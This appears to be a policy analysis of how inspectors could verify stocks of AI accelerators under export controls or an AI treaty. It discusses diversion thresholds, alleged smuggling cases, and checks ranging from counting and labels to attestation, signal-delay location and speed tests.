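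TPP can overstate an older chip's performance. An A100 has about 32 percent of an H100's TPP, but it has no hardware for 8-bit floating-point arithmetic. In a training run that uses 8-bit floating-point numbers on H100s, an A100 working at 16 bits would do only about 16 percent as many operations per second as an H100.

Analysts sometimes mix conversions. CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) expresses several chips in H200-equivalents, converting AMD's by their 8-bit speed and Huawei's by TPP. That is fine for a rough estimate of how much computing power China could buy, but in an inspection it would give the owner grounds to dispute the result.

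The choice between arithmetic and memory matters more. NVIDIA designed the H20 for the Chinese market when export controls limited arithmetic speed, and the chip has only 15 percent of the H100's arithmetic speed. But it has more memory, and *The H20 Problem*, from the Institute for Progress (IFP), another Washington think tank, puts it 20 percent ahead of the H100 at inference (running a finished model). When a model writes text, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory repeatedly, and the H20 reads about 19 percent more data per second.

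| Chip | 16-bit speed, trillion operations per second | TPP | Memory, GB | D for M = 1,000, by speed | D for M = 1,000, by memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 80 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 96 | 6,683 | 834 |
| B200 | 2,250 | 36,000 | 180 | 440 | 445 |

The two measures nearly agree for the B200 but differ by a factor of eight for the H20. An inspector who planned for 6,683 missing H20s would draw far too small a sample to catch someone who took 834 of them to run a large model. The draft treaty applies both limits, so 14 H20s count as a covered cluster by memory, although together they have the arithmetic speed of only about two H100s. Inspectors can likewise express M in each unit, calculate D for each, and plan for the smallest D.

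Even two measures leave out communication between chips, which Epoch AI's index of inference performance includes (Li 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that, by this index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. On average, each unit of arithmetic capacity thus came with about 77 percent more inference capacity than a year earlier, so an M fixed in arithmetic units would have become that much more permissive.

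There is still a case for keeping the unit simple. The treaty's drafters acknowledge that memory matters but consider it less important overall than speed, and anyone can look up a chip's rated speed. An index needs weights, which the parties would have to negotiate and an owner might try to exploit. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly publish accounts of how they use their chips, including the ratios they use to convert between types of chip. The parties to an inventory could agree to use published ratios like these.

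### Objections to a fixed quantity

After decades of nuclear inspections, people still disagree about how much missing material inspectors must be able to detect. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, explains that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg of plutonium where the IAEA uses 8 kg, because they make different assumptions about the adversary. If the IAEA adopted the lower figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often. The agency is short of money, so any change becomes a political dispute among its member states. It still uses the uranium values it published in 1980.

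Moore worries that someone could divert enough material for a weapon without reaching the IAEA's threshold. The same could happen with chips. The assumptions behind the IAEA's threshold are disputed, much as different assumptions above gave 13,000 and 32,500 H100s for the same training run. This dispute is a reason to publish the assumptions along with the number, but a weak reason to have no number, because an inspector who draws a sample of any size has implicitly chosen an M, even if nobody has written it down.

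Inference is a more serious problem. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up about 1,000 GB, so 16 H100s can hold it with memory left over. An owner who diverted 1,000 H100s could run 62 copies. If the danger comes from using a model that already exists, an M based on the chips needed to train it is far too large. The treaty's drafters concentrate on training, but they acknowledge that governments would need more invasive controls on inference as well once a model exists that could cause a catastrophe just by running.

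*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) raises a related difficulty for agreements that ban certain kinds of AI research. Inference takes relatively few chips, so checking what models are doing on monitored chips would give high confidence only if the monitoring covered virtually all the relevant clusters. A violator could also do the forbidden research on a small secret cluster and then train on large monitored ones. The missing chips would then never need to be enough for a whole training run.

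An agreement could set more than one M, as the IAEA sets different quantities for plutonium and low-enriched uranium. The M for training could be larger and measured in arithmetic speed, and the M for inference smaller and measured in memory. This helps when the dangerous use needs hundreds of chips or more, but if it needs only 16, random sampling is unsuitable and inspectors would do better to use seals, cameras or a count of every chip.

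Algorithmic progress would make even a well-chosen M too large over time. The treaty's drafters cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, an M of 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to drop to about 333 after one year and 12 after four, which is less than the draft treaty would let anyone keep unmonitored. Progress can also come in jumps. According to the same research, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress.

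The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. If a declared stock grew at that pace while M fell threefold each year, M would shrink from 1 percent of the stock to about 0.1 percent in one year and 0.01 percent in two. The number of chips to check would rise about tenfold each year until inspectors were checking nearly all of them.

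The draft treaty would restrict research that makes training more efficient, which would slow the fall in M if the restrictions worked. It would also let a technical body revise the thresholds. The body's director could change the cluster limit immediately if waiting would endanger security, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless an executive council, initially made up of the United States and China, approved it. Some of the evidence for a revision would come from training runs of 10^22 to 10^24 operations, which the treaty would permit under supervision. If models trained at that scale kept improving, the technical body would know that its limits had become too loose.

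The same arrangement could cover M, and periodic revision is probably the best available response to algorithmic progress. But each council member would have a veto and a reason to use it, because a lower M means more inspections for everyone. Moore describes the same pressure at the IAEA. The parties could reduce the temptation by agreeing at the start that M will fall by a set factor every year unless they all vote to hold it. A government that wanted looser inspections would then have to persuade the others instead of simply blocking a change.

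## Missing and diverted accelerators, and checks of presence and identity

US prosecutors believe one group sent far more accelerators to China than the 1,000 H100s in the worked example. In March 2026 they charged three men linked to Super Micro Computer, a California company that builds AI servers, with conspiring to break export controls. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder and board member, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a manager in the Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker. Prosecutors filed the indictment on March 17, and it became public two days later, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026).

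The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that three men had a company in Southeast Asia buy about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, using false papers that named the company as the final user. A shipping firm then allegedly repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth went there between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

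To hide this, the defendants allegedly set up thousands of non-working replicas where the real servers were supposed to be. Super Micro's compliance staff recorded 2,107 servers in August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026), but prosecutors allege that they were looking at replicas. Some of the replicas allegedly reappeared with new labels at a US Commerce Department inspection that December. Sun allegedly answered the inspector's questions while posing as an assistant from the buyer's law firm.

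If all 2,107 servers were replicas, a larger sample would not have helped, because any server the inspectors picked would have been a gross defect. They needed a better check, and opening one box and switching on its contents would probably have been enough.

Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026, to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). His sentencing is set for September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang has not appeared in court, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026), so the charges against them remain unproven. Liaw is due in court in May 2027. Supermicro is not a defendant, as it noted in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office*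 (2026), and it has since said that its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme.

### The scale of diversion

This is the largest of many cases. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power and roughly a third of China's.

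The estimate combines two calculations. One starts from alleged cases of diversion totaling nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, discounts them for false or exaggerated allegations, and scales up for undetected smuggling. The other multiplies the number of sellers in the Chinese resale market by the amount each one handles. Their medians are reasonably close, at about 530,000 and 700,000. The biggest unknown is the share of diversion that is detected. Epoch AI uses a range of 10 to 80 percent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may not closely resemble chip smuggling.

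Trade statistics offer some independent support. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National* (2025) had earlier estimated that 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024.

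Epoch AI counts the Super Micro case as about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100-equivalents, though it says only half may have reached China. Even half would be more computing power than most declared stocks would contain. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025 is 280,000 smuggled chips, or an average of 140,000 every six months. CNAS's 2023 inspection proposal aimed to detect 10,000 smuggled chips in six months. Inspections that met even that coarse target should have revealed diversion on this scale, provided that inspectors could choose from all the exported chips and tell real ones from replicas.

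### Counting and reading labels

Counting is the weakest check, because it shows only that the right number of objects of the right shape are in the building. An inspector can count the modules in a large hall quickly without touching anything, so the check costs little and doesn't interrupt the owner's work, though the owner has to let the inspector in. A count would expose an owner who had sold 1,000 H100s and left their slots empty, but not one who had filled the slots with replicas.

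The inspector also needs a reliable number to compare the count with. Epoch AI cites press reports that Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA chips, while NVIDIA catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The gap of about 50,000 justifies an investigation but does not show where the chips went. They could be in storage or at a site that the catalogue missed, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none reached China.

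Rough numbers can still be useful. Avellar and Grunewald point out that an inspector who knows only that a site should hold a very large number of chips can notice that the building is too small for them. The indictment in the Super Micro case alleges that the buyer had no capacity to store or use the quantities it was ordering. Comparing its orders with its floor space and power supply might have raised suspicion before anyone inspected the servers.

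Reading serial numbers takes longer, since the inspector has to find particular chips and compare their labels with the list. It is also more intrusive, because a module's label may be inside the server. A match shows only that a label with the right number is present, because nothing ties the label to the chip beneath it. In written testimony to a US House committee, Allen cites a December 2024 investigation by the news site The Information, which found that smugglers who knew an inspection was coming had copied the serial numbers of servers already in China onto other equipment.

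Labels are still worth reading because a cheat has to forge them, which takes effort and may leave traces. Finding the same serial number at two sites is also strong evidence that something is wrong.

Inspectors can count accelerators and read their labels by video, which saves travel. Avellar and Grunewald describe fixed cameras and live walkthroughs, in which the owner's staff carry a camera and an auditor tells them where to go. They rate both as less effective than a visit, partly because an owner might use AI to generate convincing fake footage. Unscripted requests, such as holding up a code or opening a particular rack, make footage harder to fake. These requests don't help detect a replica, which looks as convincing on real video as in person.

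### Opening servers and switching them on

Inspectors can detect a non-working replica by trying to use it. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors physically check that equipment works, examine labels for tampering, and compare the people they meet with a list of names and credentials the company sent in advance. The list is meant to prevent impersonation of the kind alleged against Sun.

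An inspector can open a server to count its modules, then switch it on and run a short program to check that they can compute. In a working data center, the main drawback is that the owner has to move jobs off the server first. Running the program in a warehouse is harder, because an eight-module H100 server can draw around 10 kilowatts and needs proper cooling. The inspector could have a few randomly chosen crates taken to a room with suitable power, or bring a test bench that can run one module at a time.

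This check tells the inspector that the slot holds a working accelerator, which a label cannot prove, but not which accelerator it is. The owner controls the server and could alter the serial number that its software displays. The chip might also be a working H100 that belongs on another site's list, or a weaker model.

### Attestation

Attestation verifies a chip's identity. Each chip holds a secret key, and its maker keeps a record of the matching public key, which anyone can use to check the chip's replies but not to produce them. The inspector sends the chip a long random number, and the chip uses it and the secret key to compute a reply. The number is new each time, so an old reply cannot be reused.

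A replica fails the test because it has no valid key. A real H100 with another chip's label also fails, because its reply matches the wrong entry. Each test takes little time, and software can run it on every connected chip instead of a sample. The test is hardly intrusive physically, but the owner must let an outside party's messages reach the chips, and operators of secure data centers may dislike this more than visits.

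An inspector who relies on attestation also relies on the maker. A false chip could pass if someone extracted a chip's key, or if the maker issued keys to chips it did not record honestly. US export officials may be comfortable trusting NVIDIA's records, but Chinese inspectors checking American data centers under a treaty probably would not be. They might want to compare those records with factory production records or examine a few chips in a laboratory.

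A correct reply also shows that the chip exists and is running somewhere, though not necessarily in the slot in front of the inspector. A replica in that slot could in principle pass the question over a network to the real chip in another country and return its reply. An inspector at the site can guard against this by cutting the server's outside connections during the test. A remote inspector instead has to find out where the reply came from.

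### Short-notice returns

To check where chips are, Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS draw serial numbers at random from a central registry and tell the owners to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office, perhaps within 24 to 48 hours. Staff there would check the chips and send them back. A missing, late or tampered chip would lead to an investigation.

A chip that arrives on time was probably in the country when the request went out. This is not certain, because a flight from southern China to Singapore takes only about four hours, so the proposal would have owners use an established carrier whose records show where the parcel started. A smuggler's bigger obstacle is that somebody in China has paid for the chip and is using it. The smuggler would not know in advance which module the inspectors would name, and getting it back in a day or two would be difficult.

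The check at the collection point matters as much as the deadline. Avellar and Grunewald warn that owners might send a replica, or a different chip carrying the right number, so they would train staff to recognize both. Testing the chip's key would be more reliable than looking at its label, but the office would need a machine to run the chip in.

Inspectors save the cost of travel but need secure storage and trained staff. In the worked example, 1 percent of the stock is missing, so asking for about 230 chips would give a 90 percent chance that at least one is missing. Those chips would be worth about $7 million at 2025 prices, which is a lot to keep in an embassy. The owner would lose the use of each chip for several days, but data centers already swap out failed chips, and BIS could lend replacements from a reserve. Newer hardware would be harder to send in. In NVIDIA's GB200 racks, two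 accelerators share a board with an ordinary processor, so the owner would have to send all three.

### Location from signal delay

A cheaper approach is to time a chip's reply to an attestation request. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the request and measures how long the answer takes. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, and the message has to go both ways, so each millisecond of delay allows at most 100 kilometers of distance:

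maximum distance = 100 km × round-trip delay in milliseconds

If a chip answers a landmark server in Singapore within 1 millisecond, it is no more than about 100 kilometers away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer through fiber. Indirect cable routes and equipment along the way add delay, so a slow answer could mean either that the chip is far away or that the connection is poor.

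Avellar and Grunewald note that an owner could delay a chip's replies to obscure its location, or use unusually fast connections to make the chip look closer than it is. Delaying replies doesn't help the owner if inspectors treat every slow reply as a failed check. Fast connections are a problem if inspectors judge distance by typical internet delays, but no connection can exceed the physical speed limit. Taking control of a landmark server would be a more serious attack, because the attacker could report false times. A dense network of landmarks and a registry that ties each chip to one place both reduce these risks.

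The estimated cost is under $1 million to develop the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. Nobody has to enter the building, and all 100,000 chips in the worked example could respond every day. Inspectors would therefore not need to sample the connected chips and could spend their visits on those that did not respond.

The method works only on chips that someone has installed and connected, so it would have given no information about the crates in the Super Micro case. This leaves two large gaps, which are chips in storage and smuggled chips whose new owners keep them off the landmark network. Inspectors would need a rule that every chip must come online at its declared site within a fixed time of delivery. A failure to reply after that would justify a visit.

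The other gap is precision, which the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University, puts at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Johor Bahru, in Malaysia, is less than 20 miles from central Singapore. This imprecision hardly matters to an export official checking whether a chip is in Shenzhen, but a treaty inspector checking whether 1,000 chips have moved to an undeclared building across town would need another method.

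The table compares how the checks would handle three kinds of gross defect. In the last column, the owner has filled a missing chip's slot with a working H100 from another site.

| Check | Empty slot | Non-working replica with copied label | Another site's H100 with copied label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting modules | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| Reading labels | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| Opening and switching on | Caught | Caught | Missed if the owner has altered the software |
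| Attestation at the site | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Short-notice return | Caught | Caught if staff test the chip | Caught if staff test its key |
| Signal delay | No valid reply | No valid reply | No valid reply |

### Borrowing

An owner can fill a gap at one site with chips from another, which nuclear inspectors call borrowing. Suppose the owner in the worked example declares 50,000 H100s at each of two sites but has secretly sold 1,000 from the second. Inspectors visit the first site on Monday and count 50,000. That night the owner drives 125 servers to the second site, where the inspectors count another 50,000 on Wednesday. They have counted 1,000 chips twice, so both sites look complete.

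The IAEA uses simultaneous inspections, in which inspectors visit several facilities at once or so close together in time that nobody can move material between them. This requires more inspectors on the same day, which is difficult for an agency with few staff.

Chips allow a cheaper solution, because each has its own key. The 1,000 borrowed chips would be on the first site's list, so attestation against the second site's list would expose them. This works only if no chip appears on two lists. A single registry for all sites would ensure that. If different governments or agencies kept separate lists, an owner could declare the same chip to each of them, so somebody would have to compare the lists.

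Identity checks do not detect declared chips that are used elsewhere between inspections. An owner might keep 1,000 declared H100s in a secret cluster and bring them back whenever inspectors are due. The chips would pass every test at the site because they are genuine and match the list.

Short-notice random inspections leave the owner too little time to bring diverted chips back. At some nuclear fuel plants, the operator also has to submit regular declarations to an electronic "mailbox" and cannot change them later, so it has already declared what inspectors should find when they arrive unexpectedly. A data center could file a daily list of chip identities and rack positions in the same way, since its management software probably records most of this already. The owner would have to accept inspectors at almost any time, and foreign inspectors would need visas and security clearance well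 in advance.

Seals show whether an item has been opened between visits. An inspector verifies the item, closes it with a seal that nobody can remove and replace without leaving a trace, and records the seal's identity. If the seal is intact at the next visit, the contents have not changed and the inspector can skip the full check. Seals suit crated servers in a warehouse. They are less practical on running servers because technicians open these for repairs, and each broken seal would need an explanation and perhaps a new inspection. Inspectors can instead monitor the doors with cameras. Avellar and Grunewald describe a nuclear system that adds laser scanners to cameras to detect movement around guarded items, so false video alone would not hide a removal.

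Frequent delay tests may be the most effective deterrent to diverting a chip for continuous use elsewhere. If the chip must reply from its declared site every day, the owner cannot use it in a distant cluster between inspections.

### NVIDIA's software and the Chip Security Act

Location checks are closer to routine use than the other remote methods. Researchers have tested a basic version on H100s. In December 2025 NVIDIA announced Fleet Intelligence, an optional tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centers. It uses server data and communication delays to check whether chips are where they should be, and it covers more than 100,000 of them, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). That is about 0.5 percent of the roughly 20 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI estimates exist. Avellar and Grunewald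 report that the location feature is due first on Blackwell chips, so older stocks like the 100,000 H100s in the example may have to wait.

NVIDIA has begun to make the tool compulsory for some customers. An earlier step reportedly required cloud providers in Southeast Asia to join a monitoring program to become official partners (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*). On November 30, 2026, the company said it would require Fleet Intelligence at all "neoclouds", newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips, outside the United States (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). It will also send inspectors to check sites, according to Udinmwen (2026, *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*). NVIDIA has not given a start date for the software requirement.

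Congress may soon go further with the Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025 that would have the Commerce Department require a way to verify that exported AI chips have not been diverted. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. That same month the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says NVIDIA's staff privately told him they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, but the claim of infeasibility is hard to sustain when NVIDIA has decided to impose its own tool on customers.

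On December 3, 2026, Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding a group of chip bills to the annual defense bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). His was the last approval supporters needed to attach one of them, the Chip Security Act, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the act has a good chance of becoming law. Negotiators had not released the final text by December 4.

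The committee's version gives Commerce up to a year after enactment to impose a requirement and lets it choose among several mechanisms, including periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site, so it would not necessarily lead to delay-based tests. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or unannounced, which would give owners time to prepare. The alleged staging before the December 2025 inspection suggests this concern is justified. Commerce could address it without new legislation by choosing audits with little or no notice and having inspectors select servers and switch them on.

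## Substituted or misdeclared chip models, and checks of capability

Switching on a server and running a short program does not show that its accelerators are the declared model, because a weaker chip could run the same program. Substituting a weaker chip is usually a partial defect, and anyone can calculate its size from the published speeds of the two models.

### Shortfalls between real models

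NVIDIA rates the H100 module at 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second, but only with sparsity, the shortcut that doubles the advertised figure. The "dense" speed is the 989 trillion used so far. The A100, from the previous generation, has a dense speed of 312 trillion, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). For an A100 in an H100's place:

r = (989 − 312) / 989 = 0.68

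Mixing dense and sparse speeds produces large errors. Comparing the A100's dense speed with the H100's sparse speed would raise r to 0.84. An inspector who timed a genuine H100 on ordinary data and compared the result with a declared sparse speed of 1,979 would wrongly conclude that the chip had only half its declared capability.

NVIDIA lists the H100 PCIe, a plug-in card, at 1,513 trillion operations per second with sparsity, so substituting a card for a module gives an r of 0.24. A second data sheet (NVIDIA, 2024) gives rounder figures of 1,600 for the card and 2,000 for the module, which make r 0.20. With M at 1,000 H100-equivalents, an owner would need 4,247 swaps by the first data sheet and 5,000 by the second.

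Resellers' copies of data sheets can contain mistakes. For one number format, PNY's *NVIDIA H100 Tensor Core GPU* lists the card at 51 trillion operations per second, where NVIDIA lists 756 trillion. The two lines above it also read 51, so someone probably copied that number into the third line by mistake. The simplest precaution is for the parties to agree on one data sheet per model and attach it to the inventory.

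That may be difficult for the H20. In the NVIDIA forum thread *Do we have manual/datasheet for NVIDIA H20?*, a prospective buyer posting as 12150073 could not find an official data sheet and was told to ask the sales team. IFP gives the H20's 16-bit speed as 148 trillion operations per second, so substituting an H20 for an H100 gives an r of 0.85.

The table gives r, calculated from published ratings, for several chips that an owner might substitute for an H100 module. The H100 NVL is a later card with 94 GB of memory.

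| Chip in the H100's place | r by 16-bit speed | Swaps needed for M = 1,000, by speed | r by memory capacity | r by memory bandwidth | r by link speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 0.85 | 1,176 | Surplus | Surplus | 0 |
| A100, 80 GB | 0.68 | 1,461 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| H100 PCIe card | 0.24 | 4,247 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| H100 NVL card | 0.16 | 6,426 | Surplus | Surplus | 0.33 |
| H800 module | 0 | No number is enough | 0 | 0 | 0.56 |
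| H200 module | 0 | No number is enough | Surplus | Surplus | 0 |

Working substitutes are expensive. At IFP's price of roughly $12,000 each, 1,176 H20s would cost about $14 million. They would free 1,176 H100s, worth about $29 million to $35 million at the prices in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*. An owner would probably prefer cheap replicas unless inspectors were likely to switch the chips on.

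### Chips with the same arithmetic speed

The last two rows of the table are the hard cases. NVIDIA made the H800 for the Chinese market, where it could not sell the H100. Lenovo Press, which publishes the server maker's product guides, lists only two differences between them, the speed of the links to other chips and the speed of double-precision (64-bit) arithmetic. AI training depends on the links but makes little use of double precision.

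The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800 modules, whose links carry 400 GB per second instead of the H100's 900. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) explains that DeepSeek gave each server eight fast network cards to compensate for the slower links. During training it also avoided tensor parallelism, which splits each calculation across several chips and requires them to exchange data constantly. According to IFP, the training took less than two months on 2,048 H800s.

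DeepSeek's loss therefore lies somewhere between an r of 0 and the r of 0.56 based on link speed. The true figure depends on the work and on how much effort the engineers put into avoiding the bottleneck. The parties can't wait to settle that figure before taking an inventory, so they have to choose which quantities the owner declares. If the owner declares only arithmetic speed, it could replace all 100,000 H100s with H800s without creating any shortfall, and use the H100s elsewhere. If the owner also declares link speed, and M is the link capacity of 1,000 H100s, then 1,800 swaps are enough to create a shortfall of M.

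The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but more memory, 141 GB against 80 GB. Its memory bandwidth is also higher, at 4.8 TB per second against 3.35, according to Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA HGX H200 141GB 700W 8-GPU Board*. Replacing a declared H100 with an H200 therefore leaves no computing power missing. But an H100 in place of a declared H200 falls short by a fraction r of 0.43 in memory capacity, 0.30 in bandwidth and 0 in arithmetic speed.

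A false model name is still a false entry when r is 0, and inspectors should ask for an explanation. But a true model name doesn't guarantee the declared capability, because makers sell different chips under the same name. *Otus Supercomputer* (2025) reports that the H100 modules at a German supercomputer have 94 GB of memory and a bandwidth of about 2.4 TB per second. An inspector who expected the usual 80 GB and 3.35 TB per second would find too much memory and too little bandwidth, even though the chips are genuine H100s.

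The A100 varies too. The A100s listed in *Otus Supercomputer* have 108 active processing blocks, while the custom version in *LEONARDO* (2023), a description of a European supercomputer, has 124, about 15 percent more. The H200 also comes as a card, the H200 NVL, whose arithmetic speed is 16 percent below the module's. A useful inventory would therefore list the maker's exact part number and the corresponding speed, memory capacity, bandwidth and link speed.

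### Appearance, labels and reported names

Anyone who opens the server can tell a PCIe card from a module, because the card stands in a slot and the module lies flat on a larger board. An A100 module is also easy to rule out, because its connector does not fit the H100's board. To substitute A100 modules for H100s, the owner would have to replace whole servers, and 1,461 A100s would fill 183 of them.

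Visual inspection is much less useful for distinguishing chips of the same generation. NVIDIA builds the H100, H200, H800 and H20 on the same design, called Hopper. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) lists the H100 module and the H200 card as having the same GH100 silicon. An inspector who removed the heat sink and looked at the processor could recognize a Hopper chip but might not be able to tell which model it was. Removing heat sinks also takes time and risks damaging the chips. Visual inspection requires little trust in the owner, but the inspector needs a genuine specimen for comparison, usually from the maker.

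An accelerator's label is easy to read but also easy to replace. In December 2025 the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* described an alleged scheme in which workers at US warehouses replaced NVIDIA's labels on accelerators with ones reading "SANDKYAN", the name of a company that did not exist, and shipping papers called the goods generic computer parts. These allegations appear in a criminal complaint against Fanyue Gong and were unproven when the department announced them. Another man, Alan Hao Hsu, and his Houston company had already pleaded guilty that October to smuggling and unlawful exports. Prosecutors said that Hsu and others had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, or about 5,000 to 6,000 chips at typical prices.

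The SANDKYAN case is the reverse of a partial defect, since powerful chips were allegedly shipped under a description that made them sound worthless. The replicas in the Super Micro case were gross defects. Neither case involved replacing an accelerator with a working but weaker one, so there is little direct experience of how well inspectors would detect that. Closer inspection would have exposed the SANDKYAN label, because relabeling a chip does not change its shape, memory or speed, and it would have been hard to explain why a "generic" part from an unknown brand had the weight, connectors and computing performance of an H100.

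Inspectors can also use software to read each chip's model name. This takes minutes for a whole data center and will expose honest mistakes, such as an H200 that a technician installed in place of a failed H100 without updating the list. It is as weak against cheating as a serial number read by software, because accepting the result means trusting the owner.

### Attestation and the maker's records

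Attestation moves that trust to the chip's maker, whose records give the model of each chip that responds. This can distinguish every pair in the table, including the H100 and H800, if the records give the exact part number. An A100 in an H100's slot would fail immediately, because NVIDIA's attestation is part of confidential computing, a security feature that NVIDIA says the H100 was the first accelerator to have.

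Attestation fails if someone has extracted a chip's key, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced government. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that chips should only have to show tampering, as nuclear seals do, rather than be tamper-proof. This standard seems right for an inspector who can examine the chips in person, but it helps less when the inspector only receives replies over a network.

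Attestation also fails if the maker's records are wrong, but inspectors can partly check them against other companies' records. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a system that would track every new chip through fabrication, testing, packaging and installation. They consider it feasible because few companies are involved. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes almost all advanced processors and dominates their packaging. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory.

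Suppose NVIDIA recorded 100,000 H200s as H100s. Each H200 contains 61 GB more memory than an H100, so memory makers would have delivered 6.1 million GB more than the records accounted for. Comparing memory deliveries with chip records would not reveal H100s recorded as H800s, because both models contain the same amount of memory. To detect that substitution, inspectors would have to measure the chips' capabilities.

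### Memory and speed tests

A memory test checks whether a chip has as much memory as its owner declared. The inspector sends enough random numbers to fill the declared capacity, since random numbers can't be compressed, and then asks for a calculation that uses all of them. If the chip is an H100 declared as an H200, 61 of the 141 GB will not fit and must be stored elsewhere, such as in the server's main memory.

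The inspector can detect this by timing the calculation. A genuine H200 can read its full memory in about 29 milliseconds. An H100 that had to fetch 61 GB from the server's main memory, over a connection carrying at most 128 GB per second, would need nearly half a second. Fetching it from a neighboring accelerator over the fast links would still take about 68 milliseconds. The test takes only a moment once the owner has moved other work off the chip.

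This test does nothing to separate an H100 from an H800 or an 80 GB A100. A speed test will catch the A100. The inspector gives the chip a large calculation with a known number of steps, checks the answer, and measures how long it took. Multiplying two square tables of numbers, or matrices, is a natural choice because AI training consists largely of such multiplications. In a study of power limits on H100s and H200s, *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (2026) used matrices with 32,768 rows and columns. Multiplying two of that size takes about 70 trillion operations. At their rated 16-bit speeds, the chips would need at least:

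- 71 milliseconds for an H100 module
- 93 milliseconds for an H100 PCIe card
- 226 milliseconds for an A100
- 475 milliseconds for an H20

Real chips run below their rated speed, so the inspector should compare the results with those of known H100s. Results vary slightly with temperature and between chips of the same model, but no ordinary variation would make an H100 look like an H20.

The inspector must also check that the answer is right. Repeating the multiplication would need another fast chip, so the inspector uses a well-known shortcut. He or she picks a random column of numbers, multiplies it by the second matrix and then by the first, and compares the result with the chip's answer multiplied by the same column. This takes less than a ten-thousandth of the work, and a wrong answer will almost certainly fail. The comparison has to allow for some rounding error, but the tolerance must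 be tight enough to detect 8-bit arithmetic, which can run about twice as fast and is noticeably less accurate.

A weaker chip could also pass a capability test if other chips did part of the work. In an eight-module server, an inspector who tests one module at a time can't be sure that the other seven are idle. Testing all eight at once solves this, because no module has spare capacity to help another. The inspector also has to disconnect the server from the network during the test so that chips elsewhere can't help.

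Under these conditions the inspector does not need to trust the owner or the maker, at least when looking for a deficit, because nobody can make an A100 do 989 trillion operations per second by altering its software. The inspector should time the work with a separate clock rather than the chip's own measurements. Ansari reports that the H100 already contains counters for operations, memory accesses and data sent over its links, but their designers intended them for debugging, so they are a poor defense against an owner trying to cheat.

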